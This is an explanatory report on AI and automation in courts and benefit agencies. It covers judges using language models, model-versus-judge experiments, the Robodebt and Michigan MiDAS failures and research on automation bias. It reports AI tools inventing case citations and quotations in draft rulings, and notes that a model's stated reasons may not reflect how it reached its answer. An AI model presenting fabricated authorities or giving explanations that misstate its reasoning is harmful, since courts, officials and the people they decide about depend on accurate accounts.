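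The evidence for this figure is weaker than the evidence on usage because Pakistan's records count resolved cases by district, not by judge. The researchers could therefore only compare districts by the share of judges who had received JudgeGPT with targeted training in March 2024. The median share was about 20 percent. A lottery decided which volunteers got the tool, but a district's share also depended on how many of its judges volunteered, and more judges may have volunteered where courts were improving anyway. However, the researchers found that districts with high and low shares had looked similar before the trial.

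The output figures also end in December 2024, and the judges in the control and generic-training groups did not start their courses until February 2025. The 6.3 percent therefore can't be divided between the tool and the training.

The size of the effect is a further reason for caution. If a fifth of the judges produced all the extra cases, each must have resolved about 32 percent more than before, or about 37 more a month given the trial average of 115. Yet judges with targeted training sent just over 200 prompts in their first 40 weeks, or just over 20 a month. Each prompt would have had to produce more than one extra resolved case. JudgeGPT may well have saved time, but it probably did not account for the whole increase. The researchers' estimate that the tool saved $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on the same increase.

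About 55 percent of the judges in the control group also reported using generative AI at least once a week, presumably through public chatbots. The comparisons between judges therefore measure what JudgeGPT and its course added where such tools were already common.

### Were the rulings any good?

To see whether faster courts made more mistakes, Mehmood and colleagues looked first at appeals, which judges within the same district courts hear. The appeal rate was about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases and fell by less than 1 percent at median exposure. The fall was too uncertain to pass the strictest statistical checks, but there was no sign of an increase.

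The appeal rate is a poor measure of whether rulings were correct. Only about 2 percent of cases were appealed, and a party may accept a wrong decision because an appeal costs too much. A well-written wrong decision might also attract fewer appeals than a badly written one. The share of rulings that higher courts overturn would be more informative, but appeals take years, so the researchers do not have those figures yet.

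The researchers also compared judgments that the same judges had written before and after the course. A language model, GPT-5-mini, rated the later judgment better in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42 percent for the control group. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of these comparisons. Their combined view matched the model's rating 71 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 73 percent. Length and readability did not change, and the researchers found little evidence that language about women or religion became more biased.

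The apparent gain in quality is statistically weak. It comes from at most 259 judges, who submitted the judgments themselves as coursework. A language model may also rate prose more highly when another language model has polished it. More importantly, anyone comparing two judgments in this way sees only what the judge wrote and cannot tell whether the judge believed the wrong witness.

### Models as judges

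Laboratory experiments can test correctness more directly, because their designers settle in advance which answer the law requires. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a war crimes appeal. A general had supplied an army that murdered civilians, and the question was whether he was guilty of aiding its crimes only if his help was "specifically directed" at them.

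In the original experiment, half of the judges received a precedent that required specific direction, and half received one that did not. Some judges read about a remorseful general who later worked for reconciliation, and others about an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. The general's character had no legal relevance, but the judges were more likely to rule for the remorseful man and gave little weight to the precedent. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored his character, as law students had done in another version of the experiment.

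*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a car accident case because a war crimes appeal is far from a judge's normal work. A driver injures his passenger, and her pain, disfigurement and similar losses come to $750,000. Kansas limits such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska has no limit, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court must follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must follow a vaguer standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to mean the state where both people lived.

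| Court | Accident in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law: $250,000 | Nebraska law: $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law: $750,000 | Kansas law: $250,000 |

The designers also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic, making eight versions. Of the 61 federal judges who took part, 52 percent gave the designated answer. GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. Sympathy had no clear effect on the judges' answers or GPT-5's.

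Other models' scores varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro also reached 100 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 percent and GPT-4o 90 percent, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout reached 50 percent. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so courts may now be able to buy models that would score higher.

The test was also easier than most real cases in one respect, because the facts were already settled. In the benchmark of unemployment claims described earlier, language models often decided too soon when facts were missing. The human judges were also at a disadvantage, because they had 50 minutes and no clerks.

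### Error or judgement?

Whether GPT-5 did better than the judges depends on whether the judges' departures from the designated answer were mistakes. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges misread the facts, most often about where the injured woman lived, and that others may have thought it unjust to deny her full compensation. Judges applied the Kansas limit on compensation in 31 percent of cases, although the designated answers required it in 46 percent.

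The third explanation is that some departures were not errors. South Dakota's standard tells judges to consider the place of the injury and other connections as well as where the parties live. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. Posner and Saran doubt that this was an error, and they accept that the gap between judges and models may be smaller than it looks.

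The Wyoming cases help estimate how much smaller GPT-5's lead is when the rule leaves little room for argument. Posner and Saran published the gap between GPT-5 and the judges for each of the eight versions. If each version counts equally, the judges followed the Wyoming rule about 77 percent of the time and chose the designated answer in South Dakota about 45 percent of the time. GPT-5's lead on the clear rule was therefore about 23 points instead of 48. These figures are rough because each version had only about eight judges.

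Legal realists argue that judges sometimes have to deliberately bend even clear rules to avoid injustice, and that the law develops partly in this way. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges.

In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck the limit down as unconstitutional, which supports part of this argument. But that court gave its reasons openly, so other courts could examine them. Most of the judges in the experiment did not mention the limit's effect on the injured woman. If some of them chose Nebraska law to avoid the limit, the losing driver could not answer their real reason.

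The value of GPT-5's consistency therefore depends on whose decision it is. A high court can change a rule, so a model that only applies existing rules would be a poor substitute for it. An agency adjudicator normally has to apply the rules as they stand, and claimants with identical facts have good reason to want identical results. GPT-5's consistency would be a clear advantage in that work, provided somebody had established the facts correctly.

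Posner also objected that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. This is a serious problem for courts, which must explain their decisions, but Posner thinks judges' published reasons can differ from their real ones too.

### The same question, different answers

GPT-5 gave the same answer every time it saw the same version of the accident case, but other researchers have found much less stability. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 hypothetical legal disputes and asked which side should win. The models often picked a different side when given the same question again, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and some did so on up to half of the questions. Posner and Saran also cite studies showing that small changes in wording could change a model's answer.

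These results do not necessarily conflict. The models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested are older, and the accident case may have been easier. Newer models can still give inconsistent answers in close cases. In the experiment on refund requests described earlier, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the same Airbnb refund in three of six runs.

An official could ask a model the same question several times in different words and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that the case is close. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can be consistently wrong. For example, GPT-4.1 chose the law of the state where the parties lived even when the Wyoming rule required the law of the accident's location, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming.

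Some judges have asked language models what ordinary words mean. In a dispute over an insurance policy, a federal appellate judge asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The judge disclosed this and found the answer helpful, although the case was decided on other grounds. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford objects that developers train and tune such models to produce particular kinds of answer, so they are not a lookup engine for American English. A judge who uses a model this way should at least rephrase the question and try other models before giving the answer any weight.

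### Errors in signed orders

In 2025, two US federal judges acknowledged that their chambers had issued rulings with errors that came from AI. Both explained what had happened in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, which he published that October.

In a securities case, Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion containing quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions. An intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued an order that named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law in dispute. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft it. Both chambers issued the drafts before the usual checks.

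Lawyers noticed the errors within days in the Mississippi case and after about three weeks in the New Jersey case, and the judges withdrew the rulings. A person without a lawyer might not have noticed them. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft, and staff must attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

Neither judge had personally used the tool, which suggests that a survey of judges' own habits will miss part of the risk, especially as several judges in the Northwestern survey were unsure what their staff did. One described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had already researched, and found that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

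In the survey, 20.4 percent of judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers and 17.6 percent discouraged it, while a third permitted or encouraged it and 24.1 percent had no official policy. Only 38.9 percent recalled the court administration offering them training. Training made a large difference in Pakistan, so offering it more widely looks like an easy improvement.

### What courts allow

The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales, announced in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), warns them about invented information and tells them not to enter private information into public AI tools. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026) reports that the judiciary's October 2026 position statement goes further, barring AI from determining the outcome of a case or taking over a judge's reasoning, assessment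 of evidence or discretion. A steering group under the lead judge for AI must assess new products and uses before they can go ahead.

The statement also makes judges personally accountable for checking AI output. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports its requirement that "every AI output used in judicial work must be reviewed, verified and approved". Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the United Kingdom and have web access disabled. These conditions protect confidential files, but a tool without web access cannot use a recent judgment unless the court supplies it.

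The duty to verify everything limits how much time a tool can save. Checking the grammar of a paragraph takes moments, but a judge who fully verifies the summary of a 300-page file has to read most of it. The judiciary's pilots have measured how much checking different tools need, and publishing those results would help other courts decide which uses are worthwhile.

Courts also need somewhere safe to try new models. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), an American non-profit, opened a private test environment for judges and court staff in January 2025 (NCSC, *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff*, 2025). In *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026), Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin consider judges' current options unsatisfactory and propose a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, for testing the most advanced models.

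As an example of what language models can do, Ho and Martin cite an experiment by the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who had argued a case before the US Supreme Court. Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents and had it answer the justices' actual questions. He concluded that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average advocate before the Court, although the model sometimes missed the point of a question.

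A court can learn little from a single impressive demonstration about how a model would handle its own caseload. In a test environment, judges could run models on closed cases, including confidential ones, and count the missed precedents and omitted facts. They could repeat the tests whenever a supplier changes its model. Putting judges in charge would also prevent the supplier, or a government trying to cut a backlog, from deciding which results are good enough.

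### Drafting in agencies

Agencies have gone further than most courts in using language models to draft decisions. Nevada's appeals tool drafts whole rulings from hearing transcripts. Similar delegation made up only a fifth of prompts in Pakistan.

The errors to look for differ accordingly, and a referee who checks only the legal reasoning would miss two kinds. If the transcript records "did object" as "didn't object", a well-reasoned draft will reach the wrong result, and the referee can discover the mistake only from the recording or from memory. The draft can also cite the right rule but overlook something the worker mentioned in passing.

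Colorado's tool drafts questions at an earlier stage. A bad question may waste a few minutes, and a missing one is more harmful, but the adjudicator can add it before deciding anything. An agency that is new to these tools would therefore take less risk by starting with drafting questions than with drafting rulings.

Agencies are also better placed than the Pakistani researchers to find out whether AI makes decisions more accurate. An agency could randomly assign claims to adjudicators with and without the tool. The quality teams that already audit unemployment decisions could then review a sample from each group without knowing which decisions had involved AI. The auditors would need the whole file, including any recording of the hearing, because they could not spot a draft's factual mistakes from the ruling alone.

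## When has full automation of official decisions worked, and when has it failed?

Unlike the rulings that Nevada's appeals tool drafts, many tax and benefit decisions take effect before anyone reads them. Most get little attention because nobody has reason to object.

### Births and tax returns

Swedish parents do not normally have to apply for child allowance. The birth enters the population register, the Social Insurance Agency's software reads the entry, and payments begin. The basic allowance is the same for every child, whatever the parents earn, so the software needs only a few facts.

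Income tax works in a similar way for most Swedes. Each spring the Swedish Tax Agency sends out about eight million returns, already filled in with figures that employers and banks must report. A taxpayer who agrees with the figures approves them, often on a phone, and software settles the tax. Officials examine the returns that the agency's checks flag.

These decisions suit automation because the rules need little interpretation and the data record the facts on which the law bases the decision. Mistakes are also easy to correct. Taxpayers see the figures before they take effect and can ask for a correction for several years afterwards, while parents soon notice if a payment does not arrive.

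A lack of complaints is poor evidence of accuracy, because few people report an error in their own favour. In 2020 Sweden's National Audit Office examined automated decisions on income tax, parental benefit and learner drivers' permits. It concluded that automation had made the agencies more efficient, but that they did too little to check whether decisions were correct.

Australia's government also had income data from its tax office. It used these annual figures to decide what people had earned in a fortnight.

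### Robodebt

Australian benefit recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and for many payments the amount depends on that fortnight's income. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had reported too little. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, sets out how it worked:

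1. The software took a person's annual pay from tax records.
2. It spread the pay evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that the reported figure was right.
5. If the person failed to do so, the department demanded repayment.

Suppose a man earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses his job and receives benefit for the other 13. The software averages his $26,000 over the whole year and treats him as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight. In this invented example, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200.

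| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights the software calculates a debt of $5,200. The man reported his income correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging would have been accurate for someone with the same pay all year, but almost no recipient with earnings had a fully stable income. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* attributes this finding to Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, who analysed data from the Department of Social Services. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017.

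The man in the example could have cleared himself with old payslips. But the scheme covered benefits as far back as 2010–11, so some people needed records several years old. If they could not find those records or did not reply, the department treated the average as proof.

By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. In all, it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved a class action's first settlement.

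The total includes some money that people did owe. Some recipients had been overpaid, and when the department recalculated their debts properly, they owed at least as much as it had already taken. The court declared the debts invalid because averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt, whether or not the person had been overpaid.

### Warnings that changed nothing

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had raised this problem before the scheme began, advising in late 2014 that the law required officials to use actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 ministers received a document explaining that new legislation would be needed. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and wrongly described the method of assessing income as unchanged. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes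 this history from the 2023 report of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry.

Later checks also failed to stop the scheme. Tribunals hearing appeals repeatedly rejected averaging, but the department kept using it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four people it investigated and referred nobody for prosecution, because some of the key evidence was inadmissible in a criminal court.

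Australia's Robodebt scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of income averaging were unlawful. The government cancelled the debts and promised to repay the money. Prime Minister Albanese's statement on the inquiry, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes its description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

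The Federal Court took a harsher view of Robodebt after the Royal Commission. In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful and thought a "stuff-up" the more likely explanation. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In June 2026 another judge wrote that the people who devised and promoted the scheme had disregarded individual rights, and approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from 2021. The new settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a relative or partner died partly because of a Robodebt.

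### Michigan's search for fraud

Michigan's system, called MiDAS, also compared two sets of records and left people to explain the difference. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the process. When an employer's information conflicted with a claim for unemployment benefits, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who used online accounts had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the software recorded intentional fraud.

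Claimants who replied were still found to have committed fraud if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they had indicated that they had not meant to give false information. Fraud requires intent, but the software could not test for it. It could detect that two records disagreed, and it treated the disagreement, or the claimant's failure to respond to it, as proof of dishonesty.

The software usually issued its findings at night. Claimants had 30 days to appeal before the agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If they did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

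Patti Jo Cahoo last received benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer it, and in May 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits, plus a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo had chosen electronic notices and admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, so she was partly responsible for missing the notices. But people who no longer claim benefits have little reason to check an old account, and her failure to reply was not evidence that she had lied.

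Even a timely protest did not always stop collection. Grant Bauserman objected to a demand for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015, according to the Supreme Court of Michigan's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). The agency later accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money. Afane and colleagues report that at least one person took her own life after the agency imposed $50,000 in penalties.

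### How often was MiDAS wrong?

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure, an error rate of 93 percent, from a review of some of the cases. The figure of about 20,000 people falsely accused dates from the same period. The state later reviewed every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed. The table shows the results, taken from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

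| | Decided by computer alone | Flagged by computer, then sent to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 reversals, although some people had more than one. In most of them, the agency withdrew the fraud finding but still thought the person had received too much benefit. The reversals therefore show how often the agency wrongly accused people of dishonesty, and the number who owed nothing was smaller.

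Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had also averaged wages, spreading the quarterly pay that employers reported over the weeks to show that people had worked while claiming. According to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), this averaging accounted for 72 percent of the reversals it had made by May 2017 in cases with staff involvement. Another 15 percent came after staff contacted the claimant and learned something new. The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed wage averaging.

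Michigan switched off automated fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months. The system had brought in a lot of money by then. The fund that held penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, Michigan Public reported. The state reassigned the agency's head in January 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported, and later that year it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

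The victims had mixed results in court. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages, and Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. In Cahoo's separate federal case, the court ruled in 2023 that two supervisors were immune, partly because the four remaining claimants had received notices and could have appealed before the state took any money (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

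### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials made the decisions that ruined families, and software influenced whom they investigated. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare contribution in advance and settles the amount later. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications by risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores without seeing why the scores were high. Until 2018 one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

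Officials and courts then read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs had no right to any benefit. For example, a family with costs of €10,000 might receive €9,000 in benefit and have to pay the other €1,000. If the parents could prove they had paid only €700, the authority demanded the whole €9,000 back instead of reducing the benefit in proportion. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading until October 2019.

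Official practice made the harm worse. In some fraud investigations, staff treated all the clients of a childminding agency as suspects and stopped their payments before checking each family's file. They also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which denied them an ordinary repayment plan. Because some investigations started with a childminding agency rather than a risk score, a fairer model would not have protected the families in them.

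In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families, and one of the tax authority's lawyers advised compensating them, but the authority did not follow that advice. Parents' lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the issue. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims, with compensation of at least €30,000 each.

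### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer tool for a similar task. The tool, Smart Check, scored social assistance applications to find those that needed further investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points and learned from past cases, and an employee checked the results. Smart Check was a decision-support system, so a wrong flag led to an investigation and not directly to a refusal.

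The city tested the tool on live applications from April to August 2023. Its goals, set beforehand, included finding more unlawful applications, flagging fewer people wrongly and reducing bias. According to openresearch.amsterdam, which hosts the city's project page, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The evaluators could not determine whether the model discriminated.

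Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, Trouw and MIT Technology Review obtained several versions of the model and the evaluation data. They report that the city found the model neither fair nor effective. A project summary published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund says that the city had revised the model after early tests showed bias, but that some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot. The city then dropped the model.

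The two accounts conflict on whether Smart Check was effective. They may disagree less about bias than they seem to, since a short pilot can show more false positives among women but include too few cases to rule out chance. A model can also wrongly flag fewer people overall while its remaining errors fall more heavily on one group.

Smart Check shows that a carefully designed tool may still not be good enough to use. The city learned this from a five-month pilot in which an employee checked the results, and it had goals to judge them against. The testing worked, because it led the city to abandon the tool.

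### What the cases have in common

| | Robodebt | Michigan | Dutch childcare benefit | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None for debts based only on averaging | Fraud required intent, which the software could not test | Courts accepted full repayment until 2019; use of nationality was unlawful | Not the reported reason for dropping it |
| Data | Annual pay used for fortnights | Quarterly wages used for weeks; unanswered forms | Nationality in the risk model; gaps in parents' paperwork | Past investigations, which may contain bias |
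| Burden of proof | On the recipient | On the claimant | On the parents | A flag led to further investigation |
| Staff able to correct errors | Tribunals could, for people who appealed | Nobody before computer-only findings; other staff could use the same rules | Officials reviewed files but enforced full repayment | An employee checked the results |
| Response to warnings | Officials misled colleagues and the Ombudsman | Agency rejected advice to have staff review findings | Authority did not follow its own lawyer's advice | City stopped after the pilot |

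The Swedish systems differ most clearly from the Australian and American ones in how they handle missing information. Swedish software uses facts the state already holds and does not treat a taxpayer's failure to respond as evidence of fraud. Robodebt and MiDAS both imposed debts on people who had not responded, though either program could have deferred those cases.

The failures happened partly because the agencies treated their data as proof. Australia's annual pay records were suitable for calculating annual tax, and Michigan's quarterly figures could have given the agency good reason to ask an employer for weekly ones.

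### Would a human reviewer have helped?

A reviewer with the payslips would have seen that the man in the Robodebt example earned nothing while on benefit. The tribunals did this kind of review and rejected averaging. But a reviewer told by the department to accept the average as proof would have approved the same false debt.

Human involvement seems to have helped somewhat in Michigan, where the state reversed 44 percent of the findings that had gone to an investigator, compared with 85 percent of those the computer made alone. This was not a controlled comparison, and the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. Even 44 percent is a very high reversal rate. One likely reason is that staff could decide cases with the same logic trees (flowcharts of rules) as the software, so a person could follow every step correctly and still find fraud where there was none.

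CSG, a consulting firm, had advised Michigan to have an examiner review each of the software's recommendations before it took effect. That would have been safer than no review, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. That reluctance might have protected some innocent claimants.

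Adding human review would have helped least in the Netherlands, where officials already read the files. They then applied an all-or-nothing rule that the courts supported. A reviewer could have prevented much of the harm only with the authority to demand a proportionate amount instead.

Reviewers with the necessary evidence and time can therefore catch factual errors, but they cannot correct a wrong rule they have to follow. They may also miss errors they are free to correct.

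### Was the policy to blame, or the software?

The evidence mostly supports those who blame policy. Robodebt's averaging of a year's pay takes one division, and the district court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The agency had written the logic trees that the contractor programmed. Both systems seem to have done largely what officials wanted, so testing the code against its specification might have found little wrong. In its 2026 judgment, the Federal Court likewise blamed ministers and public servants for Robodebt.

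Even so, automation was part of the problem. Officials who had to ask each employer for payslips could hardly have pursued 20,000 people a week, and some of them would probably have noticed that the debts were wrong. Each automated accusation cost the agency almost nothing, but the accused still had to do the work of answering it. Automation also left fewer staff in a position to object. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting frontline staff when designing new programmes and giving them better ways to send feedback to managers.

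Governments chose both to remove people from the process and to count on the proceeds. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and Michigan's legislature used $10 million from the penalty fund to help balance the state budget. When a government relies on this money, its agency has a reason to treat a rising number of debts as success.

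Testing on real cases would have exposed the averaging error before either system sent a letter. The Australian department could have obtained payslips from a few hundred former recipients with irregular work and compared their true debts with those the software calculated. Michigan could have done the same with weekly wage records, and had experienced staff interview a sample of the people the software would have accused. Someone outside the department that expects to save money should choose the cases and publish the results, because in Australia the people who knew about the problem were also defending the scheme.

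## Why does human review miss errors, and what improves it?

Agencies rely on human review to catch a computer's mistakes before they harm anyone. This is hard because reviewers see finished answers, most of which are correct, and have to notice the few that are wrong. Researchers have found several reasons why people miss these errors, although many of the experiments used online workers instead of officials.

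### Following wrong advice

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows the advice is wrong. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for instance by signing an unfounded refusal. It can also lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Omission errors are easy to forget when designing a review. In a controlled test, the British redaction tool that Malmqvist and Barber built found 97 percent of the names in planning documents but only 92 percent of the signatures. An officer who checked every suggestion but didn't read the document would still publish the signatures the tool missed. The tool cut the median time per document from 65 seconds to 35, which leaves little time for reading. Users accepted 92 percent of the suggestions, but that could be because the suggestions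 were good or because the checking was careless.

The best evidence on caseworkers comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports, based on administrative records. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered that the tool had misread some records, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low.

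De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done up to December 2017.

| What staff saw | Share of reports they investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | About 30% |
| Score of 11 to 15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that the correct score would not have triggered | 57% |

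Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. They investigated underestimated reports about twice as often as others with similar scores, so they must have seen signs of risk elsewhere. More than half of the underestimated reports they investigated led the county to provide services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated reports in the same score range.

They were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They overrode the "mandatory" label in 43 percent of the cases where it was wrong, but also in 34 percent of all cases that had it. Since most scores were correct or nearly so, a wrong label probably made an override only a little more likely. But some overrides of correct labels may have been justified, because the score is not based on what the caller says.

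De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the original records and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. The study could not test either explanation because it analysed past events rather than an experiment.

### Why studies of automation bias disagree

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing small tasks quickly and have no stake in whether someone reoffends. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three other studies of experts doing familiar work found some bias, but much less.

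These results should not reassure agencies too much. Experts in an experiment know they are being studied, while an adjudicator with a long queue may behave more like an online worker paid by the task. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research on London police officers who used live facial recognition on the job and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

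### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. In experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat a mistake. Some participants knowingly gave up accuracy to keep control over the result.

Hotline staff in Allegheny County used their tool's score to choose different cases, but did not follow it blindly. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the reports that it would have labelled "mandatory". Afterwards they investigated 71 percent of these reports, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45 percent. Many American judges, by contrast, have often overridden risk scores.

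It is hard to predict whether an agency will see automation bias or aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that automation bias is more likely when a task has an answer that people could find out, such as a diagnosis, and that aversion is more likely when the task involves predicting behaviour. But most of the studies that found automation bias in the 2025 survey were about predictions.

The same reviewer can also make both mistakes, following bad advice in one case and rejecting good advice in the next. A warning to trust the tool less would then reduce wrong approvals but increase wrong overrides. To reduce both, the reviewer needs something that helps tell good advice from bad, such as access to the original records.

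### Accepting advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also accept advice more readily when it confirms a prejudice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

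Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran an experiment with 904 people, who were more likely to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. They then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this pattern. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had happened shortly before the second experiment, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could return as memories of the scandal fade.

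One study found no automation bias in either group, but it measured bias differently from most other research. It tested whether people follow an algorithm more than an expert who gives the same advice. Someone who accepted wrong advice from both would count as unbiased in this test but would still approve the wrong decision.

Even if reviewers override the right number of decisions overall, they may correct errors for one group and let them stand for another. An agency can check for this by comparing override rates across groups, then re-examining a sample of decisions from each.

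### Time, skill and blame

Reviewers are less likely to correct a mistake when doing so takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction required extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Many review screens likewise require a written explanation to override a suggestion but only one click to approve it.

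The effect of time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Across 560 assessments, wrong advice turned a correct judgement into an incorrect one 38 times (about 7 percent), while correct advice corrected a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The numbers are small, and the findings may not carry over from judging images to reading long benefits files.

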